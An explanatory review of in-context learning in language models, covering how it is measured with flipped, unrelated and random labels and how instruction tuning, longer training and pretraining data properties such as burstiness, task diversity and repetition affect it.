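# How instruction tuning, longer training and data mixture affect in-context learning in language models

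## What is in-context learning, and how can a change in it be measured?

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities. They are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Researchers noticed in-context learning in GPT-2, and it drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, because changing the prompt was enough to make the same model translate, answer questions or do arithmetic.

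Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give the example prompt "hello->bonjour thank you->merci goodbye->". A capable model continues with "au revoir". The two completed pairs are demonstrations, also known as shots. A prompt with several demonstrations is few-shot, and a prompt with none is zero-shot. The prompt here doesn't mention French or translation, so the model's answer depends on the relation the two pairs share.

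The words "au revoir" are not on the line either, so they must come from the weights, which stored the French for "goodbye" during training. Answering from such stored associations, whatever the prompt shows, is called in-weights learning (IWL). Most everyday prompts draw on both in-context and in-weights learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested the two separately in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on images of handwritten characters instead of text. Each input held eight images with their labels, followed by an unlabelled image, the query. To test in-context learning, they took two characters that were not in the training data, assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, showed four examples of each and asked for the label of one more image. The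 weights could not supply these labels, so any score above one half had to come from the context. To test in-weights learning, they used a query character from the training data with its usual label and kept that character out of the other eight images. Only the weights could then supply the answer, and a guess would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

The split is less clean in full language models, because it is hard to be sure what a training set of trillions of tokens left out. In-context learning is also loosely defined. Lampinen and colleagues would apply the term wherever earlier context lowers the error on later predictions. This would include following a zero-shot instruction or working out which noun "it" refers to. Most experiments use the narrower sense, learning from demonstrations.

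### Training stages and attention heads

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each next token in a huge collection of documents, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Developers choose the data mixture (which sources, in what proportions) and how long to train. The result is a base model. In-context learning appears as a by-product, without being an explicit training objective.

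Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on instructions paired with good responses. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more targeted dataset, and in instruction tuning the loss is usually computed only on the response. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) describes a common version in which developers rephrase existing language tasks as instructions and put demonstrations into some of the training inputs. Instruction tuning can therefore train a model to learn in context, though on tasks whose labels have their usual meanings.

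Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people or another model have picked the better one. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so the model learns which answers to avoid as well as which to imitate.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward function scores them. The reward may come from a second network trained on human comparisons, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and a chat model has usually been through several stages of it, which makes it hard to trace an effect to one stage. Wei and colleagues therefore compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM rather than GPT-3 with its instruction-tuned relative InstructGPT, because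 they could not establish that instruction tuning was the only difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, or even that the two shared a base model.

An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from one position in the text to another. For every token, the head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each earlier token to get a match score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) gives the output as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. A transformer's other layers treat each position separately, so a demonstration can affect the answer only through attention heads. These include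 induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

### The question that Anwar and colleagues posed

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, set out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions. The first problem is that nobody has a good account of in-context learning (ICL). They ask how design choices affect ICL, particularly instruction tuning and prolonged training. Early evidence suggested that instruction tuning makes models rely more on their priors, and ICL faded in some experiments as training continued. They write that understanding such effects "may provide us with tools to modulate the strength of ICL in LLMs".

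Anwar and colleagues want such tools for safety reasons. Attackers can use in-context learning to get round a model's safeguards, and a capability that appears only with the right prompt is easy to miss before release. They also hold that in-context learning is central to what makes language models useful, so reducing it across the board would sacrifice too much usefulness. Their phrase implies that in-context learning has a single strength that training can raise or lower. But current measures do not all track the same quantity, and some can rise while others fall.

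### The measures and what they miss

The simplest measure is the few-shot gain, which is accuracy with demonstrations minus accuracy without them on the same questions. It takes little compute and shows whether demonstrations are worth including. But training changes both accuracies. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) points out that instruction-following models without demonstrations have even outperformed base models with them, which leaves less room for demonstrations to improve accuracy. The gain also combines the effects of everything a demonstration conveys, from the spelling of the labels to the rule that connects them to the inputs.

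In-context learning can also be measured more broadly, without a task. Text later in a document is easier to predict than text near its start because the model has more context. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined the ICL score as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the context helped more. Aoyama and Wilcox smooth the score by averaging over tokens 40 to 60 and 450 to 550. They also subtract in the other order, so a positive score in their paper means the context helped.

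The score combines every kind of help that context can give, so it doesn't isolate any one of them. It also misses improvements in prediction that occur before the 50th token. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the score was nearly the same for a tiny two-layer network and for one with 13 billion parameters, once each had passed an early point in training at which the score jumps. The large models predicted better everywhere, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A training decision that changed how a model uses the opening lines of a prompt could therefore leave the score unchanged.

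*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) avoids part of this problem by holding the predicted text fixed. Let ℓ(D) be the total loss on a context D, ℓ(Q) the loss on a query text Q alone, and ℓ(D⊕Q) the loss on the two joined together. The gain from context is ℓ(D) + ℓ(Q) − ℓ(D⊕Q), which is the loss on Q without the context minus the loss on Q with it. Deleting one part of the context and running the model again gives the value of that part. This method is more exact than comparing two positions in a document. But the gain is still a difference between results with and without context, like the few-shot gain, so it also shrinks when training makes Q easy to predict unaided.

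Other tests change the demonstrations so that stored knowledge gives the wrong answer, or none. In the flipped-label test, every demonstration has the opposite of its true label, so positive film reviews are marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". The demonstrations then conflict with the model's semantic prior, which is the meaning it would give a label without any demonstrations. Wei and colleagues score the answers against the true labels, so a low score is a sign of in-context learning. A model that scores 80% with normal labels will score 20% if it follows flipped ones perfectly. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models fell no lower than about 50%, which is hard to interpret because it could mean that the model extracted no rule or that the prior and the demonstrations cancelled out. Instruction-tuned models have been found to follow flipped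 labels less than their base models do, but this does not by itself show that they learn less from context, because the score depends both on how well a model extracts a rule and on how strong its prior is.

Labels with unrelated meanings remove the conflict between the demonstrations and the model's prior. The demonstrations mark one class "foo" and the other "bar", and only they show which label goes with which class. Chance accuracy is 50% for two classes. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Wei and colleagues found that PaLM scored about chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. Even meaningless labels can carry a bias. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, noticed that models tend to treat "0" as negative, so they randomly reassigned the labels for every prompt. This test doesn't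 measure whether demonstrations can override the prior, so a model could score well on it and still follow its prior when a prompt contradicts it.

Another comparison is to ask the same questions twice, once after demonstrations that fit them and once after demonstrations that do not. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the labels and the layout but replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text, and accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. The content of the inputs therefore matters, but the reason is unclear. Fitting demonstrations may raise accuracy, or unrelated ones may only lower it, and a third run with no demonstrations is needed to tell which.

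The remaining measure does not assume a single right answer. Sorensen and colleagues show a model several outputs from a source that it cannot know in advance, such as one person's answers to a survey or draws from a random distribution, and record the probability it gives to the next one. For the k-th output the loss is −log p(yₖ | z, y₀, …, yₖ₋₁), where z is a short description of the task, and they average over different values of k. This measures in-context steerability, their term for how well a model shifts its output probabilities towards a new pattern shown in the prompt. Probabilities show shifts that a count of right answers misses, but they also reflect overconfidence. On a values survey, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B correctly predicted 42.1% of individual answers with a loss of 1.50, while the post-trained version predicted 40.4% with a loss of 4.10. The post-trained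 model was almost as accurate but far too confident. An average over k cannot show whether it also adapted more slowly. That requires the ICL curve, which plots the score against the number of demonstrations.

### Task recognition and task learning

Several of these tests exist because of a result from Min and colleagues, who replaced the correct labels in demonstrations for 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, though it should have fallen sharply if models learned the rule from the demonstrations. The pattern held in nearly all of 12 set-ups, which combined six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters with two prompting methods. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and models still did much better with randomly labelled demonstrations than with none.

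Min and colleagues tested which parts of the demonstrations helped. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself, so seeing which answers are allowed helps. The kind of input text also mattered, as the unrelated sentences had shown. So did the layout, since showing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, worked about as badly as showing no demonstrations, or worse. They concluded that the models learned no new task from the prompt if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, but that they did if learning is defined more loosely, to include adapting to the format and the range of answers.

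Pan and colleagues call the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations only to identify a task it already knows, then relies on what it has stored. In task learning, it uses them to acquire a rule that it did not hold, or one that contradicts what it holds. Random labels isolate recognition, because the pairing of input and label carries no information. To isolate learning, the study used abstract labels in a prompt that does not describe the task. Across 16 datasets and three model families, the score with random labels improved little with larger models or more demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was already about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. The score with abstract labels started low and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations,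 the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the normal ones.

That explains much of Min and colleagues' result, since most of their models were small and they used 16 demonstrations by default. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label experiment on newer models, with every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt, and measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. Where a model did better than guessing to begin with, random labels almost always made it significantly worse. The largest model they tested, LLaMa-2 70B, got worse on all nine tasks. They also built a task that no model could have seen before, identifying which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. The LLaMa-2 models learned it from demonstrations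 alone. But when the demonstrations contradicted a model's prior, performance typically improved for a while and then levelled off before the model fully followed the new rule.

This evidence contradicts the claim that models learn no new tasks from prompts, at least for larger models. But a good few-shot score on a familiar task is still weak evidence of task learning, because a model can get most of that score by recognizing the task. Min and colleagues reported exceptions, including a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial sentences. Task recognition and task learning are also not clearly separate. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that seems to learn a mapping to numbers or letters might instead be matching the patterns in the demonstrations to concepts it already has, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

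The distinction matters when studying training decisions because the two abilities may not change together. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they compete during pretraining. If few-shot performance is measured only as a single score before and after a change in training, that score could stay the same while one ability replaced the other.

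### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer fine-tunes a base model on a task with two possible answers, so that guessing gets 50%. Before fine-tuning, the model scores 50% zero-shot and 75% few-shot. Afterwards it scores 80% zero-shot and 82% few-shot. Both scores rose, but the few-shot gain (the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score) fell from 25 points to 2. A chart of that gain alone would make it look as if the model had lost nearly all of its in-context learning.

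Fine-tuning reduced the benefit of demonstrations, whether measured in points or as a share of the model's errors. Before fine-tuning, demonstrations removed half of the errors (25 points out of 50). Afterwards they removed a tenth (2 out of 20). The drop has at least two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have put the task into the weights, leaving the demonstrations with nothing to add. Or it may have damaged the model's ability to use demonstrations, in which case the 82% score with demonstrations is the zero-shot ability plus a little noise. With 100 test questions, a common number in this literature, the standard error on a score of 80% is about 4 points, so the 2-point gain may be due to chance.

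To tell the explanations apart, the developer needs a test that a model cannot pass using only what it learned in training. The developer can keep the same inputs, replace the labels with "foo" and "bar", randomly choose which class each word stands for in each prompt, and run both models. Adding a test with flipped labels shows whether the model's prior has become harder for examples in the prompt to override. The table gives invented scores for the base model and three fine-tuned models with the same headline numbers.

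| Test (accuracy, %) | Base model | Fine-tuned, ICL intact | Fine-tuned, prior harder to override | Fine-tuned, ICL lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, normal labels | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Few-shot, normal labels | 75 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Few-shot, unrelated labels | 72 | 73 | 71 | 51 |
| Few-shot, flipped labels (scored against the true labels) | 35 | 34 | 76 | 80 |

The top two rows cannot distinguish the three fine-tuned models. The results with unrelated labels show which one has stopped learning from demonstrations, and those with flipped labels then separate a model that can still follow demonstrations that contradict its prior from one that cannot. That difference could matter a good deal for safety, since a prompt that tries to override trained behaviour is more like the flipped case than the unrelated one.

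The new test can reveal a loss only if the base model does better than guessing on it. If the base model had scored 52% with unrelated labels, it would have had nothing to lose. Kossen and colleagues likewise exclude every case in which a model given correct labels does no better than guessing. Running the base model with random labels would also be useful. If it still scores 73%, then most of its original 25-point gain came from task recognition, and the examples mainly served as a reminder of the task and its format, which fine-tuning made redundant.

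Fine-tuning may also have made the two classes easier to tell apart, which would help with "foo" and "bar" too and could hide some damage. A task that was not used in fine-tuning gives a cleaner test. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026), a mathematical study of simplified attention models, defines the fine-tuning task by a vector θ₀ and calculates the few-shot error on both θ₀ and its opposite, −θ₀. Low error on −θ₀ can only come from the demonstrations, because fine-tuning taught the model the opposite task.

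### Other confounds

The wording and layout of a prompt can change a model's score even when its in-context learning is the same. Chat models are trained with special markers around each message, which base models don't need. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ICLEval*, ran every model without a chat format, which keeps the prompts consistent but tests chat models in a format they weren't tuned for. Sorensen and colleagues tried three prompt formats on each post-trained model and kept the best result, so a low score for those models is harder to attribute to layout. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses no instructions, only strings from an artificial grammar, and tests whether models assign a higher probability to new valid strings than to similar strings that break the rules.

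The way a model splits text into tokens can distort a result. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a passage contains a random string such as 521351caba13f591, and the model has to complete the string from its first half. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.89, while LLaMA3, with 70 billion, scored 0.64. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tokenisers. The larger model did better on all of their rule-learning tests, so its lower score here is not good evidence that it is worse at in-context learning.

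Ceiling effects hide changes when accuracy is near its maximum. Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy often stopped rising after a few demonstrations while the probability of the correct label kept improving. In the worked example, if disputed labels capped accuracy at 83%, a few-shot score of 82% would leave almost no room for demonstrations to help, however well the model used them. Reporting probabilities alongside accuracy partly solves this, though overconfidence remains a problem.

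Benchmark contamination is the hardest of these problems to rule out. If the test questions were in the pretraining data, a model can answer them from memory, so zero-shot accuracy rises and demonstrations look useless. Longer training on more text makes it more likely that the benchmark was included, and the few-shot gain may shrink for that reason alone. Fine-tuning on data that resembles the test has a similar effect, and Anwar and colleagues list such targeted training among the things that confound evaluations. The safest tests use material that cannot have been in the training set, such as Kossen and colleagues' private messages or freshly generated random strings. *CL-bench* (2026) is an attempt to do this on a larger scale and with realistic work. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and each task depends on knowledge that the model has to take from the supplied context.

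## Which pretraining data make a model learn in context?

During pretraining, a model learns to use examples earlier in its context only where this lowers the loss more than stored associations would, and how often that happens depends on the data. Researchers can change one property at a time in small synthetic datasets. With natural text, they have to remove, reorder or add material and retrain, which is closer to what developers do but makes the results harder to interpret.

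### Bursts, rare classes and skewed frequencies

In their experiments with handwritten characters, Chan and colleagues kept each character's label the same throughout training, so a model could memorise every label and ignore the eight labelled images that came before the query. They varied how often those eight images contained the answer. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appeared three times among them. Another character also appeared three times, so a model could not succeed just by giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were random and the eight images hardly ever contained the answer.

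A model can solve a bursty sequence by recalling a memorised label, or by finding the matching image in the context and copying its label. Copying is a single operation that works for every character, including new ones, but only when the context contains the answer. Recall helps in every sequence, but the model has to learn each label separately. Training on a larger share of bursty sequences should therefore favour copying. As expected, it improved in-context learning of new characters and worsened in-weights learning.

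Having many rare classes also favours matching. Each character is the query in about one in 100 sequences when the training data has 100 characters, and about one in 1,600 when it has 1,600. With more characters, the model therefore has far fewer chances to store each label but just as much practice at matching. When 90% of sequences were bursty, going from 100 to 1,600 characters improved in-context learning, and rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 classes improved it again. Fewer views per character cannot be the whole explanation, because the model with 1,600 characters memorised labels more slowly even after seeing each character the same number of times. Neither burstiness nor a large number of classes was enough on its own to produce in-context learning.

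Two further changes made memorising less useful and strengthened in-context learning. Chan and colleagues gave each character several possible labels and picked one at random for each sequence, so the model could memorise the candidates but needed the context to tell which one applied. They also varied how much the images of one character differed, from a single fixed image to drawings by 20 people. The second result surprised them because varied images make the whole problem harder, but the variation hurt memorising more than it hurt matching.

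Ordinary text has similar properties. A surname in a news report may be rare in the corpus, recur ten times in that report and refer to someone else in the next one. According to a summary of this research in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), in-context learning takes much more training to emerge, or never emerges, when the data lack these properties.

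In the experiments so far, every character was equally common, and models became better at either learning in context or memorising characters, but worse at the other. Language models can do both, so Chan and colleagues tried a Zipfian distribution, in which the x-th most common character appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. A larger α means a steeper drop from common to rare characters. With α = 0, all characters were equally rare, and the model learned in context but memorised nothing. With a steep skew, it memorised the ten most common characters and lost in-context learning. Near α = 1 it kept both abilities, presumably because a few characters were common enough to be worth memorising, while the many rare ones meant that matching characters to examples in the context was still useful. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1, though Chan and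 colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

The data alone were not enough, since recurrent networks (an older design that processes a sequence step by step, without attention heads) never beat chance at in-context learning on the same sequences. In another synthetic task, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that repetition within the context made in-context learning appear about four times faster, and repetition across training sequences made it appear about twice as fast. But too much repetition produced strategies that failed on test sequences without repeats.

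### The number of training tasks

Chan and colleagues tested whether a model could attach a label to a new image. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can learn a new rule. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The prompt gives up to 16 pairs of an input x and an output y = w·x + noise, and the transformer predicts each output from the pairs before it. Each pretraining sequence uses a vector from a fixed pool of M vectors. The test uses new vectors drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution as the pool.

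This problem is simple enough to work out the best possible predictor. If the task always comes from the pool, the best predictor is one that remembers the pool, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). It estimates w as a weighted average of the stored vectors, where the weight of vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ is proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

and σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored vector that fits the examples well gets nearly all the weight.

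If the task can be any vector from the distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression, which stores no tasks:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X and y collect the inputs and outputs seen so far, and I is the identity matrix.

The dMMSE predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates of w, even in one dimension. Suppose the pool contains only w = 1 and w = −1, σ² is 0.25, and the prompt contains four examples, each with x = 1 and y = 3. The dMMSE estimate is almost exactly 1, the closer of the two tasks in the pool, and more examples cannot raise it above 1. Ridge regression gives 12/4.25, or about 2.8, and gets closer to 3 with every further example.

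With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE, nearly optimal on the pool and poor at new tasks. With more tasks, its error on new ones fell gradually towards that of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then looked for the number of tasks at which further training on the same pool starts to help with new tasks instead of hurting. They held the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences. Extra training moved the model towards dMMSE and away from ridge regression below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and towards ridge regression above it. Below the threshold, the ability to solve new tasks can appear early in training and then fade.

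The result above the threshold is surprising because dMMSE would give a lower training loss. The model also had ample opportunity to learn the pool, since the standard run included 128 million sequences, or roughly 4,000 to 8,000 for each task near the threshold. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the model had blurred the task vectors together because it could not store so many precisely. They gave dMMSE the best possible amount of blur, and the transformer still did better on new tasks. Capacity matters somewhat, since a smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy.

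The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, reaching about 2¹⁶ tasks at 32 dimensions. This is slow compared with the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially. Raventós and colleagues take this as a hint that language models might also learn tasks quite unlike their training text. But they concede that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks, let alone count them.

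### Parallel structures in natural text

Web pages and books contain few lists of inputs and outputs like those in a few-shot prompt. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that models learn to use such prompts from looser patterns called parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in one context window that follow a similar template. In one of their examples, a medical text mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013", and the first phrase works a little like a demonstration for the second.

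To find pairs of phrases that share a pattern, the researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 model for one step on the earlier phrase and measured how much the log-probability of the later phrase's last token rose. A large rise suggests that the two phrases share a pattern. Testing every pair separately would have taken too much compute, so they trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time, which gave scores that correlated at 0.71 with those from separate tests. The pairs they found included repeated phrases, matching punctuation, shared grammar and some patterns that depended on knowledge, such as basketball players followed by their positions. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

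Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the altered text. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the input, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. Disrupting parallel structures reduced accuracy above chance by 51% on average, while disrupting random tokens reduced it by about 2%. After fine-tuning on the same tasks, the two groups of models were almost equally accurate, so the disruption had damaged their ability to learn from the prompt, not the underlying skills.

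Repeated phrases were only part of the cause. When Chen and colleagues left repeated phrases intact and disrupted only the other parallel structures, the score still fell by 38%. Even copying got much worse, although the repeated phrases were still in the data. Disrupting tokens that depended on distant text but weren't part of a parallel structure lowered the score by 17.5%.

The result has two limits. First, the effect fell from about 70% in the smallest model, with 117 million parameters, to a little under 40% in the two largest, and the study tested no model above about 1.6 billion. Second, and more importantly, the random tokens appear exactly where a pattern would have predicted the next word, so training on the altered text penalises a model for relying on patterns. Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because it makes a model unlearn what it already has. The result therefore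 shows that such training can destroy in-context learning, but not that a model trained from scratch without parallel structures would fail to develop it.

### Related documents in one window

The context window in pretraining is often longer than a document, so developers usually fill it by joining documents at random. The earlier documents then don't help the model predict the later ones. In *In-Context Pretraining*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) changed only the order of the documents. They converted each of 235 million web documents into a vector, found its ten nearest neighbours and built a path in which each document was followed by its most similar unvisited neighbour. They cut the path into windows of 8,192 tokens. Every document appeared once, so the model was trained on the same 306 billion tokens as a model given the documents in random order.

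They trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters from scratch. On seven classification datasets with 32 demonstrations, training on related documents raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 74.9%. The paper gives these averages as 66.0% and 71.3%, which match its scores only if the Amazon reviews dataset is left out. The advantage persisted with different numbers of demonstrations.

Other results suggest that the higher few-shot accuracy reflects greater use of context and not just a better model all round. On NQ-Swap, where a passage contradicts a fact that the model may have memorised, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 39.6% to 45.8%. Without a passage, scores on trivia questions stayed at 17.0% on one dataset and fell from 49.3% to 48.0% on another. Shi and colleagues suggest that their model memorises less. This pattern resembles the trade-off in Chan and colleagues'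 small transformers, though it is much milder, and it is the best evidence that burstiness has a similar effect in a real corpus.

The type of repetition mattered here too. A simpler method put each document in a window with its nearest neighbours and let documents recur in several windows. It did worse than random order on all seven classification datasets, probably because the model overfitted to the popular documents. Near-duplicates also hurt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 8.3 on Wikipedia when Shi and colleagues left near-duplicates in, 7.3 when they removed them, and 8.2 with random order. A model can predict a near-duplicate by copying the earlier text, so it gets little practice at harder predictions.

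### How much of this is copying?

Repetition in pretraining data controls whether a model forms induction heads, the attention heads that copy text from earlier in the context. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on web text and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of passages had a repeat. If this copying were the source of in-context learning, developers could control in-context learning by changing how often text repeats.

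They then generated text from the statistics of real word pairs and separated frequency, which is how often an earlier token reappears, from reliability, which is how often the same token follows it as before. Induction heads were more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, the heads formed once reliability reached 0.3, but at a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, however often tokens recurred. Earlier text has to predict what follows well, as well as resemble it. Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences always met this condition, because labels never changed within a sequence.

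But induction heads are not the same as few-shot learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on the Pile, a large collection of web text, books and code. They removed the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the previous token. The model still read those tokens but was not trained to predict them. Its accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% below that of a normal model. A control model, trained with the loss removed from an equal number of random tokens, copied almost perfectly.

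On 34 few-shot tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as giving a country's capital, the altered model scored 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. Some of the normal model's score still came from copying, because a demonstration sometimes had the same answer as the query. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such demonstrations, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. The altered model could clearly still learn in context, although both models were weak overall and it did much worse than the normal one on a few sentence-level tasks when those demonstrations were included.

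Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added repeated random text to the training data. They inserted 20 random tokens, followed by the same 20 tokens again, before half of the training passages at first and gradually reduced that share to zero. In models with 130 million and 500 million parameters, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot scores barely changed. With 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple few-shot functions. It also predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 14.1 against 14.9. Sabry and Belz kept total computation fixed, so the random strings displaced some natural text, which may explain part of that difference.

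These experiments, together with Chen and colleagues' finding about parallel structures that are not repeats, suggest that exact repetition mainly teaches copying. Tasks that need a new answer seem to depend on looser patterns. Deduplicating within documents or adding repetitive data could therefore change a model's copying much more than its few-shot learning.

### Definitions, exercises and code

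Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested whether a small change to the data mixture can alter how a model uses its context. They used a task in which copying gives the wrong answer. The prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives "zud-or-um" as the translation of "big one zud", and the model has to translate "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example will write "wug-or-um".

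Yang and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, for a billion tokens. At the start, the copied answer received 82% of the probability that the model divided between the two answers. Neither ordinary text nor the addition of natural passages that define a term and use it later changed the model's preference for copying. They then replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents that defined endings and asked for combinations of them. The copied answer's share fell almost to zero within 50 million tokens, of which about 1.5 million were synthetic. The model also learned to write the correct word, and its loss on ordinary text changed by less than 0.001.

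When a natural passage defines a term, a model can often predict what follows without using the definition, which may be why such passages had no effect. The endings in the synthetic documents changed every time, so the model could not predict them from memory. These documents resemble an extreme version of Chan and colleagues' characters with several labels, and they show that this property can matter in a language model too, at least when developers add it deliberately.

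The benefit was narrow, however. When Yang and colleagues trained larger models on the same kind of documents, the models did not reliably improve on other tests of combining rules, and two got worse on one of them. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of a broader set of short exercises, which a language model had written from real documents. Each exercise had a definition and a question that only the definition could answer. With made-up labels, this model's few-shot accuracy was higher than that of a copy fine-tuned on the original documents, by 17.6 points on TREC (a set of questions to classify by type), 17.2 on DBpedia and 3.7 on Yahoo. It was also more accurate on all three when the prompt swapped the usual labels. But it was no better at the word endings, and it scored a few points lower on a set of reasoning tasks that also rely on definitions in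 the prompt.

The evidence on code is weaker, because the available mixture studies measure benchmark accuracy, not how much a model learns from demonstrations. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that a larger share of code strongly helped some tasks and widened the differences between tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. Models trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of inference between sentences and slightly higher on a third. Nine mixtures are too few to support firm conclusions from such correlations, and the paper warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Even training directly on a task does not always have a visible effect. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only 30% of the training mixture and found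 that the amount of data for a task detectably affected performance on that task in 14 of 27 cases.

### Rare words and task diversity in real corpora

Experiments on natural text support the role of burstiness, but the evidence for Chan and colleagues' other two main properties is weaker. Chen and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2023), who looked for pretraining text that affected the weights in a similar way to few-shot examples. This text contained more rare tokens than average. This fits the idea that rare items encourage in-context learning, but it is a correlation, and rare tokens may be common in text that is useful for some other reason.

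The evidence for a skewed distribution comes from synthetic data. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial languages with uniform, bell-shaped and Zipfian word frequencies. Induction heads formed with all three when repetition was frequent and reliable, provided that each token influenced the next, and with none when repetition was rare and unreliable. The shape of the distribution mattered only between these extremes, where induction heads formed only in a Zipfian language with categories of similar words. This suggests that skew has less to do with whether copying develops at all, which is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that skew let a model keep both kinds of learning. Exact repeats are common in natural corpora, although *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) found that the rate differs substantially between kinds of text,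 such as news and social media. That study also argues that exact repeats help to stop in-context learning from fading.

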